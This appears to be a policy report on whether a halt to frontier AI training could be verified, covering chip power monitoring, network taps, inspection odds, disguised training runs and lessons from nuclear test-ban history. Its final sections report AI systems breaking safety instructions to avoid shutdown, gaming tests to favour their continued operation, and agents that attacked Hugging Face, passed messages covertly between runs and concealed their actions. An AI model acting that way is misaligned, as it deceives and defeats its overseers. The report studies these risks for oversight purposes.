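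Several layers of monitoring together can be much more likely to catch a violation than one. If three layers each had a 60% chance of catching a violation, and their failures were independent, they would have a 94% chance together. But a state that wanted to cheat would look for the weakest point. If inspectors would catch 95% of false reports about known data centres but only 30% of hidden data centres, the state would build a hidden one.

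Security features inside the chips could give the clearest view of what the chips are doing, but they are the hardest to trust. Baker and colleagues report that a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security module in 2020 despite its high security rating. Manufacturers often can't fix such flaws in finished chips. Replacing all 20.2 million frontier AI chips at the 2025 price of an H100 would cost more than $600 billion.

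Separate devices avoid some of these problems, because engineers can design them for security rather than speed and add them to existing data centres. But each side has to believe that the other hasn't tampered with the devices. The operator fears a hidden transmitter, and the inspectors fear a sensor that reports whatever the operator wants. Cankaya notes in *Catching misreporting about ML hardware use, Part III* that nuclear arms-control researchers tried and failed for three decades to build electronics that both sides could trust.

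Whistleblowers and interviews need no new technology. Frontier models have also required so many people that keeping one secret would not be easy. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google listed 1,254 to Gemini. However, a state could pick a small team and watch it closely, and fewer people will know about a project as AI does more of the research.

### Following one data centre

Researchers have proposed ways to combine these methods. Suppose a data centre has 10,000 H100s, and its operator declares that they only run a permitted chatbot.

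Inspectors first check the building for undeclared cables, then install a power meter and put taps on every link to the outside world. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) describes a design in which the taps turn the traffic into hashes. A hash is a short code calculated from data, which changes if the data change but can't practically be turned back into them. The inspectors receive only the hashes. The operator keeps the data and can monitor the inspectors' cable through an optical splitter to make sure nothing else leaves.

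The inspectors then choose some records at random. Because they already hold the hashes, the operator can't rewrite a record after learning which ones they chose. If 1% of the records are false, a sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that 3,200 samples would catch misreporting of 0.1% of records with 96% confidence. The sample size needed doesn't depend on how much traffic the data centre handles, so sampling is practical even for a very large one.

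The operator sends the chosen records to a small, secure computing centre. The inspectors supply and guard its computers, and the operator controls what information leaves the building. The computers check that each record matches its hash, then run the recorded request through the declared model. The new answer should closely match the recorded one, though rounding differences can prevent an exact match. Inspectors learn only whether the records passed.

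Any failed sample would raise an alarm. If all the samples pass, the operator has told the truth about the work it declared, but the chips may also have done undeclared work, so the inspectors have to add up the hours. In a 30-day month, 10,000 chips can work for 7.2 million chip-hours. The declared requests should have taken 6.5 million, but the power meter shows that the chips were busy all month. That leaves 700,000 chip-hours unexplained, which also raises an alarm.

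H100s running at 40% of peak speed can perform 10²⁴ FLOP in 700,000 chip-hours. Scher and colleagues' draft treaty would ban training runs at that level. If the limit were 10²⁶ FLOP, the operator would need more than eight years of gaps of that size to reach it.

An alarm doesn't prove that anyone cheated, because inefficient software could also explain the missing hours. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors first ask for an explanation, then investigate more closely, and demand a temporary shutdown of the chips if doubts remain.

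Cankaya and colleagues point out that taps on the building's outside links wouldn't directly prevent secret training, though they would make it hard to get the finished model out. Taps between the chips could provide more direct evidence.

### What researchers tested in 2026

The most encouraging experiments measured power. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a sensor around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 chip. They recorded it training and running 17 AI models and doing 25 other kinds of work. From five seconds of data, their software told training, running and non-AI work apart with 97% accuracy.

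They then disguised the training in four ways. A version of the software that hadn't seen the disguise still caught at least 99% of cases for three of them, but only 48% to 88% for the fourth. That rose to at least 98% when they added a rule to detect when the chip updates the weights. The disguises also slowed training by 28% to 69%, so a cheat would have needed more chips or more time.

Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, used the same model of chip but recorded its permitted work and had software flag anything that looked different, so the software didn't need examples of cheating. It detected all 188 periods of training he hid among permitted work, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

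One false alarm is too few to give a reliable rate, but at that rate, 10,000 chips with such sensors would produce more than 1,000 false alarms an hour. Inspectors would have to look for alarms that occur on many chips at once, which a large training run might well produce because its chips work in step.

The approach also depends on an uncorrupted recording of the permitted work. Kimpson found that if the operator corrupted the recording, the system could miss hidden training without raising any alarms on permitted work, so inspectors would have no sign that it was failing. He used a very small model, with 168 million weights, and didn't test an operator who adjusted the disguise after studying the detector.

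A power meter on a whole building would be cheaper than one on every chip. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) presents a method that tracks the once-a-second rhythm of training in power use, even when that rhythm speeds up or slows down. The method detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. Only one of eight disguises defeated it in short recordings, and over a full day it still detected at least 87% of the runs that used that disguise.

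The successful disguise also made training less efficient. In small tests, a model needed 93% to 267% more compute to reach the same quality, so a 29-day run would take 56 to 106 days. Inspectors would have more time to notice the run, though the extra time might not help if the disguise kept working.

Kimpson and colleagues simulated the building's power use, so their results are weaker evidence than the measurements on real chips. Their meter also identifies training only by the rhythm of its power draw, so other work with a similar rhythm would set it off.

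### What is ready and what is still on paper

Scher and Thiergart gave each method a rough feasibility rating and estimated how long it would take to develop. The ratings and estimates are judgements from late 2024, not test results. They assumed the cheater might be a state willing to spend billions of dollars, a much harder opponent than most companies.

Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes a more recent assessment by Amodo Design, the firm that hosted the chip in Gargiulo and Kulp's experiment. Amodo found significant progress on the algorithms for re-running work. It rated three areas as not on track: the security of the computers that would do the re-running, the installation of taps, and the physical security of the sites. Nobody had begun attacking the re-running system to find its weaknesses.

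| Method | Feasibility in 2024 | Estimated development time | Current state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switching chips off and checking their power | High | Under 1 year | Needs only ordinary equipment |
| Registers of what chips are doing | High | Under 1 year | Ordinary record-keeping, which inspectors must check |
| Limits on traffic between groups of chips | High | Under 1 year | Needs small changes to existing equipment |
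| Comparing power use with recordings of permitted work | High | Under 2 years | Laboratory test on one chip |
| Adding up the hours of declared work | Medium | Under 1 year | Depends on good sensors and re-running |
| Re-running samples of declared work | Medium | 1–5 years | Algorithms ahead of secure equipment |
| Chips that can serve models but not train them | Medium | 1–4 years | Serving chips exist, but some can also train |
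| A secure processor beside each AI chip | Medium | 2–5 years | Early design |

Traffic limits are the most promising of the nearly ready methods. Inspectors would let chips communicate freely within groups of, say, 128 but allow very little data to pass between groups. They could enforce this with network equipment, cameras and visits, without reading any code. The limits would hinder some permitted work, such as producing video. Developers could also get around them with better training methods. If chips needed to share corrections only once every 100 steps, the exchanges in the earlier example would take 12 days instead of more than three years.

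Baker and colleagues are less enthusiastic about merely distinguishing training from serving, which they treat as a supplement to the six layers because it can't show what kind of model someone is training or whether that model follows the rules. This is a serious weakness for a treaty that bans only dangerous training, but it matters much less for a halt on all large training runs.

Network taps for monitoring AI chips are still mostly designs. Cankaya and colleagues have published one, and expect a demonstration version to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months. Even CAISI, the US testing centre, could probably afford that. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* suggests that engineers could in principle build a whole monitoring system from parts already on sale. A demonstration would only be a start, because a real system would have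 to handle the traffic of 100,000 chips or more and survive attacks by a hostile state.

Governments have supported some early work. According to Baker and colleagues, the UK AI Security Institute ran a pilot with Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined to test models confidentially, using security features in existing chips. ARIA, a British government research agency, commissioned a 2025 report on secure processors for AI chips, which Gargiulo and Kulp cite. Lucid Computing, which has an interest because it sells verification technology, proposes a European testbed where attackers would try to defeat different combinations of sensors, taps and re-running. Baker and colleagues also want governments and donors to pay for pilots and for teams that try to break the equipment.

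### What a halt could rely on today

If the US government ordered a halt next month, a monitoring expert could tell it how to verify that a data centre had shut down completely. Inspectors could cut the power, check the backup generators and stay on site. Scher and colleagues' draft treaty falls back on this method whenever inspectors can't be confident about what chips are doing. But a complete shutdown would also cut off every hospital and business that used the models running there.

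A halt that left models in service would disrupt society less but be harder to check. With some months to refit networks, a government could limit network traffic and support those limits with power meters, site visits and whistleblowers. Inspectors could learn more by reading the code, if the operator accepted the risk of exposing its secrets. Without seeing the code, an expert couldn't yet promise to confirm that a hostile state's data centre was serving only permitted models.

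The US government could rely less on monitoring if it halted only American companies, because staff could report executives who lied and courts could punish them. The same equipment might therefore be good enough to check on OpenAI but not on China.

Development times also affect how long a halt should last. If engineers began work on secure processors only when a two-year pause started, the processors might not be ready until the pause was over. Because chips and algorithms keep improving, Baker and colleagues think governments probably can't enforce any fixed limit indefinitely.

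### Who the experts are

Monitoring a halt would take several kinds of specialist. Data-centre engineers know how much power and network capacity a computing job should need, but many work for developers or cloud companies that rent chips to developers. Hardware-security researchers can judge whether an operator could tamper with a sensor. Energy analysts can interpret a building's power use. Satellite analysts can help find a data centre but can't see what its chips are doing. Scher and Thiergart doubt that images could distinguish AI data centres from others.

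Few people seem to specialise in monitoring AI chips. The three power studies and the network-tap design from 2026 have only ten authors between them. Two of them, Mauricio Baker and Gabriel Kulp, also helped write the report on the six layers. Amodo Design hosted the chips for both experiments on real hardware and graded the field's progress. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) has 27 authors, but many of them specialise in policy rather than hardware. In *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, Cankaya urgently calls for more people with skills in networking, hardware and security.

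None of the ten authors lists a frontier developer as an employer. They come mainly from universities, small research organisations and MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. The University of Oxford has also set up a laboratory that combines hardware design with AI governance, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Hardware AI Governance Lab*. This makes the field more independent of developers than chip engineering is, but its members have other interests. RAND earns much of its income from the US government. MIRI campaigns for a halt, so it has an interest in persuading people that governments could verify one. Scher and Thiergart's admission that most methods need years of development is more credible because it weakens their own institute's case.

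Electricity companies could supply more experts. Kimpson and colleagues note that grid operators already treat the power swings from AI training as an engineering problem, so some of their engineers know what these swings look like. These engineers don't depend on developers for access to models, although data centres are valuable customers for their employers.

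## Compliance experts: would cheating by companies and states be caught?

Power meters and network taps work only in data centres that inspectors know about. A company or state that wanted to break a halt would probably use an undeclared site, or do its research on too few chips for anyone to notice. Arms-control inspectors, export-control investigators, auditors and intelligence analysts have long experience of finding what people hide, but not yet of finding secret AI projects.

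### What inspectors know about cheating

In the 1980s, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states don't divert nuclear material to weapons, regularly visited Iraq's nuclear complex at Tuwaitha. They checked the material Iraq had declared, while Iraqi scientists worked on a secret bomb programme in other buildings on the same site. Volkswagen programmed its diesel cars to detect an official emissions test and cut their pollution only while the test lasted. Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy by measuring exhaust on the road. In both cases the official checks worked as designed, but the cheats could evade them because they knew what the checks covered.

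Each profession looks beyond the agreed check in its own way. Export-control investigators look for a buyer with no trading history, or an order much larger than the buyer could use. Auditors compare records kept by different people, because a company can falsify its own chip register more easily than its electricity supplier's bills. Intelligence analysts work from fragments, such as an intercepted call, and have to consider whether someone planted them.

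The IAEA and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons combine three sources of information: states' declarations of their sites and materials, inspections to check those declarations, and intelligence from other states. Even a false declaration helps, because inspectors can disprove it. In 1992 North Korea declared that it had extracted a small amount of plutonium once. The IAEA's samples implied that it had done so several times, and American satellite images pointed to two hidden waste sites. When the agency demanded to see them in 1993, North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons. The inspectors had caught a violation but could only report it to the UN Security Council, and North Korea tested a nuclear bomb in 2006.

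States also negotiate how much inspectors may see. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, any member can demand a "challenge inspection" of any site in another member's territory, and the host can't refuse. But the host can wait up to 108 hours after the inspectors reach the country before letting them into the site, and it may cover equipment and log off computers to protect unrelated secrets. These rules suit chemicals, which leave traces. An AI developer could wipe its records in minutes, and an inspector would need to examine its computers. Scher (2026) notes in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* that no member has ever used the right to a challenge inspection. One reason may be that an accuser who finds nothing makes an enemy and loses credibility.

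Suspicious findings often have innocent explanations. Suppose inspectors visit 100 suspicious buildings, one of which hides a banned data centre. They have a 90% chance of detecting the data centre and a 5% chance of wrongly flagging each of the other buildings. They should expect about five false alarms, so a flagged building has only about a 15% chance of being the data centre. An experienced inspector would look for a second kind of evidence, such as chip purchases, before advising a government to accuse anyone.

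### How soon would inspectors find a hidden site?

Suppose each quarterly inspection has a 20% chance of finding a hidden data centre. The chance that all eight inspections in two years miss it is 0.8⁸, or 17%, so inspectors have an 83% chance of finding it in that time.

This assumes that every inspection is a fresh chance, whatever happened before. Real inspections may fail repeatedly for the same reason, such as a site deep inside a military base. Suppose half of all hidden sites are impossible to find and inspectors have a 40% chance of finding each of the others at every visit. The average chance at the first inspection is still 20%, but the later results are much worse:

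| Time since inspections began | Chance of discovery if inspections are independent | Chance if half the sites are impossible to find |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 20% | 20% |
| 1 year | 59% | 44% |
| 2 years | 83% | 49% |
| 3 years | 93% | 50% |

More inspections of the same kind would never raise the second figure above 50%. Inspectors would need another source of information, such as a defector. The chances of detection could also improve over time, because inspectors learn from each visit and cheats make mistakes.

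Quarterly inspections may be too slow, even with an 83% chance of finding the site within two years. The IAEA bases its deadline for detecting missing material on how long a state would need to turn it into a bomb. For ready-to-use plutonium, the agency aims for about a month. An AI project could be as fast, since 1,000 H100s could reach the draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in 29 days. A quarterly inspection has about a one-in-three chance of falling within those 29 days and then a 20% chance of finding the site, so inspectors would catch the run about 6% of the time. To have a 95% chance of catching it, they would have to inspect every two days.

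Late discovery would still let a government seize the chips, but not necessarily the model, whose weights could fit on a portable drive.

The risk of getting caught might deter cheating. A company executive who faced prison would probably not accept an 83% risk, or even a much smaller one, but a state that expected a decisive military advantage might accept even the 83% risk.

### Why research is harder to check than chips

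The draft treaty would restrict some research as well as compute, because better algorithms would otherwise weaken the compute limits. In a June 2026 paper, Aaron Scher, the treaty's lead author, examines how governments could verify compliance with the research restrictions, but he does not settle which research they should ban.

Research needs far fewer chips than a frontier training run. Scher cites a study in which his colleague Peter Barnett found that about half of the innovations behind two large models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, had needed fewer than eight H100s. The draft treaty makes owners register only groups of more than 16, so a team could develop many such ideas without using registered chips. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find all groups of eight. Researchers can also take their ideas to another country without moving any equipment.

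Some facts would help inspectors. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large models, so researchers eventually need more chips to test their ideas. Scher also estimates that only thousands or tens of thousands of people could advance the frontier, few enough for governments to interview many of them. If the research became a crime, most would probably stop. He guesses that total effort would fall to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, though he calls the figure speculative. If progress slowed in proportion, a year's advances at the earlier pace would take 10 to 100 years.

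AI that does its own research would change this calculation, because copies of a model would replace some of the people who might defect or tell their spouses about a secret project. Governments could monitor AI systems more intrusively than people, but only if they had found the chips running them.

Scher catalogues 28 mechanisms, in four groups:

| Target | Number | Examples | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
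| Secret projects | 8 | Whistleblowers, intelligence gathering, interviews, international search warrants, sting operations | A small, loyal team may leave few clues |
| Declared organisations | 12 | AI review of code, resident auditors, monitoring of work computers, advance registration of research plans | Staff may do the banned work elsewhere |
| Declared chips | 5 | Checks for new training methods, scans of what users ask models to do | Miss any chips outside the system |
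| Spread of dangerous tools and knowledge | 3 | Preventing the development or theft of models that can do AI research | Algorithmic secrets can be short and easy to leak |

Five of the 28, such as educating researchers about the rules, are not strictly verification. Others are weak. Scher would require five or more employees from different divisions to sign a statement that their organisation does no banned research, but he admits that this would not stop a highly competent cheat. Scientists have not established that lie detectors work for screening, but he includes them because even an unreliable signal might prompt a closer look.

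He expects whistleblowers and intelligence agencies to be the best at finding secret projects. The US Securities and Exchange Commission offers a model for rewarding informants. It pays them 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. But a closed society can keep a large secret for a long time. The Soviet Union employed tens of thousands of people in a banned germ-weapons programme, and Western governments did not understand its scale until a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989.

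For declared organisations, Scher favours automated checks of code and of the work that models do. He also proposes catching cheats through their need for compute. A secret team might invent a better training method on eight chips, but it would need thousands to get the full benefit. If it took the method to a registered data centre, inspectors reviewing the training code would see an undeclared technique. This would not work against a state with a large hidden data centre, which Scher considers the hardest problem.

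Many of these measures would be intrusive. Scher acknowledges that a government could use monitoring of researchers' computers to suppress dissent or harmless science. A lawyer who has defended scientists against surveillance would be a useful second adviser. Although Scher's institute campaigns for a halt, he says he remains uncertain how easy verification would be.

### Who would inspect, and who could refuse?

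The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would create an Executive Council, initially made up of the United States and China, and a technical body to run inspections. The technical body would have to pass everything it learned to both countries, and both would keep using their own intelligence agencies, so neither would have to trust the inspectors' summary.

A member with credible evidence could ask for a challenge inspection. If the Council agreed, the host would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours, and officials could meanwhile search people and vehicles leaving the site. Each country would face at most 20 challenge inspections a year. If a country had 100 equally suspicious buildings and only one was a hidden data centre, 20 inspections would have a 20% chance of reaching it.

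The Council acts only by consensus, which is the draft's weak point because the United States or China could veto an inspection of its own site. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of its executive council's members vote to stop it within 12 hours. The United States and China might refuse to join on those terms, but without such a rule the draft's inspections would be weakest against the two countries most able to cheat.

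The draft gives an accused country 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to explain itself. The Council could then order more monitoring, make the country give up hardware or call for sanctions. Here too, an accused Council member could block the decision. The treaty would also let individual countries take "protective actions", including cyberattacks and, as a last resort, military strikes on data centres. Someone would have to judge, possibly within days, whether an unexplained power reading was good enough evidence for an airstrike.

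*Taking control* (Miotti, 2025) proposes a multinational consortium that would enforce a worldwide limit on compute and run emergency drills to measure how long it takes to stop a training run or withdraw a model. Governments could adopt the drills without the rest of the plan. But the consortium would be the only organisation allowed to build the most advanced AI, so it would police everyone else while judging the safety of its own research.

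### The nuclear test ban, 1958–1963

Governments faced a similar question in the late 1950s, when the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain began negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. The Americans who knew most about bombs worked in the laboratories that tested them. One was Edward Teller, a physicist at the Livermore laboratory and a leading promoter of the hydrogen bomb.

Teller and his colleague Ernest Lawrence had already influenced President Dwight Eisenhower in 1957 by telling him that further tests could produce a "clean" bomb with very little fallout, which would have removed the main public objection to testing. Herbert York, who ran Livermore, had calculated that such a bomb would weigh three to five times as much as a standard one, according to Brotherhood of the Bomb's *Notes for Chapter Nineteen*. That was a serious drawback for a weapon that had to fit on a missile.

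A nuclear test ban was hardest to monitor underground, where an explosion shakes the earth much as a small earthquake does. In September 1957 the United States carried out its first fully contained underground test, Rainier, with a yield of 1.7 kilotons (1,700 tons of TNT). The Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the weapons programme, announced that instruments had detected it no more than 400 kilometres away. Richards and Zavales (1996), in *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT*, recount that scientists protested and the commission raised the figure to 3,700 kilometres, because a station in Alaska had recorded the test. The new figure was generous, since the Alaskan station had recorded many similar signals that day.

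Eisenhower got other advice from the President's Science Advisory Committee, which he created in November 1957 under James Killian of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Several members, including the physicist Hans Bethe, opposed unlimited testing. A panel led by Bethe reported in April 1958 that 24 stations in the Soviet Union, backed by mobile inspectors, could detect explosions down to one or two kilotons. Teller correctly objected that the panel had ignored deliberate evasion. The panel also judged that the political advantages of a ban outweighed the risks, although it included no diplomats or political scientists.

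That summer, Eastern and Western scientists met in Geneva for the Conference of Experts. The three American delegates were Lawrence, who opposed a ban; Robert Bacher, who cautiously supported one; and their chairman, James Fisk, who was neutral. The scientists had data from only one underground nuclear explosion. The Soviet side proposed 100 to 110 monitoring posts. Two American physicists calculated that identifying 90% of one-kiloton events would take about 650 posts. The experts settled on a British compromise of 160 to 170 land posts, which they expected to identify 90% of events of five kilotons or more.

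They did not settle who would inspect the rest. The West wanted every suspicious event to lead to an inspection. The Soviet Union wanted a commission to decide each case, with a veto for every member. The draft AI treaty would give the United States and China a similar veto.

Formal negotiations and a temporary halt to testing began that autumn. In January 1959 the Americans presented data from new underground tests, Hardtack II. The experts' system relied on the first movement of the ground, which is upward everywhere after an explosion but downward in some places after an earthquake. The new data suggested that this movement was harder to see than the experts had thought, and that 10 to 15 times as many earthquakes resembled an explosion of a given size. Their system would therefore work only down to about 20 kilotons, rather than five.

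Some of the bad news came from people who did not oppose a ban. In the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation Among Principals of Geneva Test Group*, Killian presents the new findings and Fisk calls the data considerably more reliable than Rainier's. Killian also appointed a panel to improve the system. In its report, the State Department's *Report of the Panel on Seismic Improvement*, the panel warned that the sample of explosions was small and said it had not considered concealment.

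At Teller's suggestion, scientists at RAND had worked out that exploding a bomb in a large enough underground cavity might make its seismic signal up to 300 times weaker. Barth points out in *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations* that the monitoring system could then have missed an explosion 20 times the size of the Hiroshima bomb. Bethe, who wanted a test ban, checked the theory and helped present it to Soviet scientists at a second technical meeting in late 1959. The Soviets first refused to discuss it, then disputed the physics.

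The scientists at that meeting disagreed even about explosions that had already happened. The Americans calculated that a one-kiloton test would register as magnitude 3.65, while the Soviet scientists said 4.2, partly because they excluded stations with weak readings. The difference mattered because small earthquakes are much more common than larger ones. On the American figure, monitors would have to tell such a test apart from 25,000 earthquakes a year, while the Soviet scientists' final estimate was 3,000. Barth found that every scientist's position matched his nationality, even though the Americans disagreed among themselves about whether a ban was desirable.

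The two sides then bargained over the number of inspections. The United States asked for about 20 a year on Soviet territory. Better records showed that the Soviet Union had fewer earthquakes than the Americans had assumed, and President John F. Kennedy reduced the demand to between eight and ten. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered two or three. In 1963 they settled for a treaty that banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water but allowed them underground. Countries carried out more than 1,500 underground tests over the next three decades.

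### Were the objections wrong or self-serving?

Many of the pessimistic estimates were badly wrong. Carl Romney, an Air Force seismologist, told Congress in 1959 that the Soviet Union and China would have 100 to 500 earthquakes a year that nobody could distinguish from a five-kiloton explosion. Richards and Zavales put the true number at approximately zero. By the late 1960s seismologists could monitor as well as the United States had wanted in 1963, although nobody had built the Geneva network. They had found that earthquakes produce much stronger surface waves than explosions that appear equally large by other measures. One of the main papers on this appeared in June 1963, two months before the treaty was signed.

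Teller was still partly right. In 1966 an American test in a cavity weakened the signal by a factor of about 70, less than the predicted 300 but enough to matter. However, an earlier and much larger nuclear explosion had created the cavity, and a cheat would have had to hide that explosion too. The critics' fear of a sudden return to testing was also justified. The Soviet Union ended its moratorium in September 1961 with a huge series of tests that it had clearly prepared beforehand. Bethe's own review found that the Soviets had done much of the preliminary research during the moratorium.

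The laboratories had a stake, since a complete ban would have ended much of their work. Norris Bradbury, the director of Los Alamos, supported the 1963 treaty only if the government kept up a vigorous programme of underground tests. But self-interest can't explain all the objections. Teller opposed even the limited treaty, which left his laboratory plenty to do, and he seems to have sincerely feared the Soviet Union. Romney didn't work for a weapons laboratory, and Bethe defended the cavity theory even though it hurt his own cause. The objections were partly wrong and probably partly self-serving, but nobody in 1959 had enough data to show which parts were wrong.

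The laboratories' influence is easier to see in the questions people studied. Teller prompted a search for ways to cheat before anyone had paid for a comparable search for ways to catch cheats. Killian's panel helped correct this by recommending far more money for seismology, which had received about $0.7 million a year in the United States. Kennedy later created an arms control agency and appointed Glenn Seaborg, who was more open to a ban, to head the Atomic Energy Commission. These advisers gave the two presidents a second opinion, but new measurements were needed to show who was right. Government funding for seismology rose more than thirtyfold in the early 1960s, and the new instruments eventually produced the evidence that proved the pessimists wrong.

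Better advice might not have produced a full nuclear test ban in 1963. Richards and Zavales doubt that the Senate would have approved one even if Kennedy and Khrushchev had agreed on how many inspections to allow.

A government considering an AI halt could ask developers' engineers how they would evade it, since they may think of methods that inspectors would miss. It should give other people the money and access to test those methods, and decide for itself how much undetected cheating it can tolerate. Monitoring nuclear tests turned out to be easier than it looked, but the same may not be true of AI. Eight chips in a basement produce no signal comparable to the waves from an underground explosion, which travel through the whole planet and which no government can stop at its border.

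### Whom the inspectors work for

Few compliance experts would lose money from a halt, but most have worked for a government, and many still do. An intelligence agency may run data centres that it doesn't want foreigners to inspect, which would give it a conflict of interest when advising on whether a rival could cheat.

Analysts who miss a secret weapons programme may ruin their careers, while those who raise a false alarm can usually say that caution was justified. This can lead them to overestimate threats, and political pressure can bias their estimates in either direction. In 2002 American intelligence agencies judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. UN inspectors returned that November and found no evidence of active programmes, but the United States invaded in March 2003. Its own search later showed that the agencies had been wrong.

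International inspectors aren't always free of national control either. In 1999 US officials admitted that American spies had worked undercover on UN inspection teams in Iraq, which gave other states a reason to refuse inspectors in future. In 2002 the United States led a successful campaign to remove José Bustani, the head of the chemical-weapons inspectorate, early in his second term. An international tribunal later ruled the dismissal unlawful. An AI inspectorate would need a chief whom neither Washington nor Beijing could remove alone. The draft treaty only partly protects the director's independence, because it lets the two governments recall the director jointly.

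Secrecy makes these biases harder to correct. Seven Western stations detected the Soviet Union's first underground nuclear test in October 1961. Supporters of a test ban would have welcomed this evidence, but according to Richards and Zavales few if any of them knew about it, and the test did not appear widely in public lists until the 1980s. An agency has good reasons to protect its sources, but secrecy also lets it withhold facts that would weaken its case. A government could let a few outside scientists with security clearance see the raw evidence and report any disagreement directly to the legislature.

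Scientists outside government can sometimes collect the evidence themselves. In 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to place seismometers near the main Soviet test site in Kazakhstan. American university scientists helped to run them, and the results gave the public debate about detection its first measurements from inside the Soviet Union that didn't come from either country's weapons programme.

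## External scientists: is the danger great enough to stop?

A government has no reason to count chips or search for hidden data centres unless it thinks frontier AI is dangerous enough to stop. External scientists can test what the models do and check companies' safety claims. But nobody can measure the chance of a catastrophe, and experts who have seen much the same evidence put it anywhere from far below 1% to well above 10%.

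### What scientists can establish

A capability test shows scientists the least a model can do. A model that breaks into a test network has that ability, but a failure is much weaker evidence, because a better prompt or a longer attempt might have worked, or the model might have held back. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) warned in July that leading systems are getting better at producing misleading test results that favour their own continued operation.

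Misbehaviour is harder to measure because it may be rare. If a model behaves well in all of 3,000 trials, scientists can be 95% confident that it misbehaves in fewer than about one in 1,000 tasks. But a model that carries out a million tasks a day could still misbehave up to about 1,000 times daily. This limit also holds only if the model behaves the same way in use as in tests.

Scientists can also examine a developer's safety case, its written argument that a model is safe enough to train or release. They can sometimes do this without the model by checking the reasoning, as METR did when it judged that an Anthropic risk report relied on a staff survey with too small a sample. A flaw in the argument means the company hasn't shown that its model is safe, but it doesn't prove that the model is dangerous.

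An expert estimating the chance of a catastrophe from any of this has to guess at events that have never happened. Suppose a disaster requires a model to pursue a harmful goal outside the laboratory, gain enough money or computing power to act on it, and keep going when people try to stop it. One expert gives each step a 10% chance, assuming the earlier ones have happened, and another gives each 50%. The first expert's estimate for the disaster is then 0.1% and the second's is 12.5%. They differ by a factor of five on each step and 125 overall, and no existing test would show which of them is right.

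### The International AI Safety Report

The governments that met at Bletchley Park in Britain in 2023 commissioned the International AI Safety Report, a regular review of the science chaired by Yoshua Bengio. The second edition (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), published in February, has more than 30 writers, most of them from universities and research institutes. The UK AI Security Institute and Mila, the Quebec institute that Bengio founded, provided the staff.

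Specialists comment on early drafts. A full draft then goes to a panel of experts nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations, a group of senior researchers, and companies and civil society groups. Eighteen companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft, and about 30 civil society groups reviewed the 2026 edition. Developers can object to a sentence but can't remove it themselves, because the writers decide what to change after considering the comments.

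Having company staff comment on drafts is a sensible way to use people with a conflict of interest. An engineer at OpenAI may spot a mistake about training that professors might miss. But readers can't easily tell which passages changed because a company complained. The UN's climate panel, the IPCC, deals with this by publishing reviewers' comments and the authors' replies.

The International AI Safety Report makes no policy recommendations, so it cannot recommend a halt. The government nominees give only technical feedback. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which a government that acts early may lock in measures that don't work, while one that waits for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm. They leave governments to decide which mistake is worse.

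The 2026 edition does contain findings that are relevant to a halt. Several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because their tests couldn't rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Testing before release had also become less reliable, partly because models more often exploited loopholes in the tests. But an annual report goes out of date quickly in this field, and this one came out in February, five months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

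### The UN panel

The UN panel can respond faster because it is allowed to publish short briefs between its annual reports. Its 40 members came from more than 2,600 candidates in 140 countries, according to the United Nations. The General Assembly approved them by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against (Euronews' *UN creates first global AI safety panel as tech insiders sound alarm* (2026)). The United States, which has more power over frontier developers than any other government, therefore opposed appointing the scientists who might advise it.

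Panel members serve for three years in a personal capacity and promise not to take instructions from any government or other source, although a few work for AI companies. They wrote their first report in three months, holding one three-day meeting and more than 60 online meetings. The report states a broad consensus, and no member has to endorse every point. Staff at the United Nations University helped with the drafting but answered to the panel on the report's content.

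The panel found that reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous AI are lacking, and that in laboratory tests AI systems have broken safety instructions to avoid being shut down. It also pointed out that government experts mostly see the test data that developers choose to share. It drew no confident conclusion about some dangers. For example, AI is lowering the expertise needed to make biological weapons, but the panel said the extent of the risk remains poorly understood.

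In September, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) drew two lessons from the Hugging Face attack. The immediate one is that OpenAI neglected basic cybersecurity. The more serious one is that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and conceal what they do. dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance* reports that the agents had passed messages between separate test runs through a software tool not designed for that purpose, and that some chose to "sacrifice" themselves for the group.

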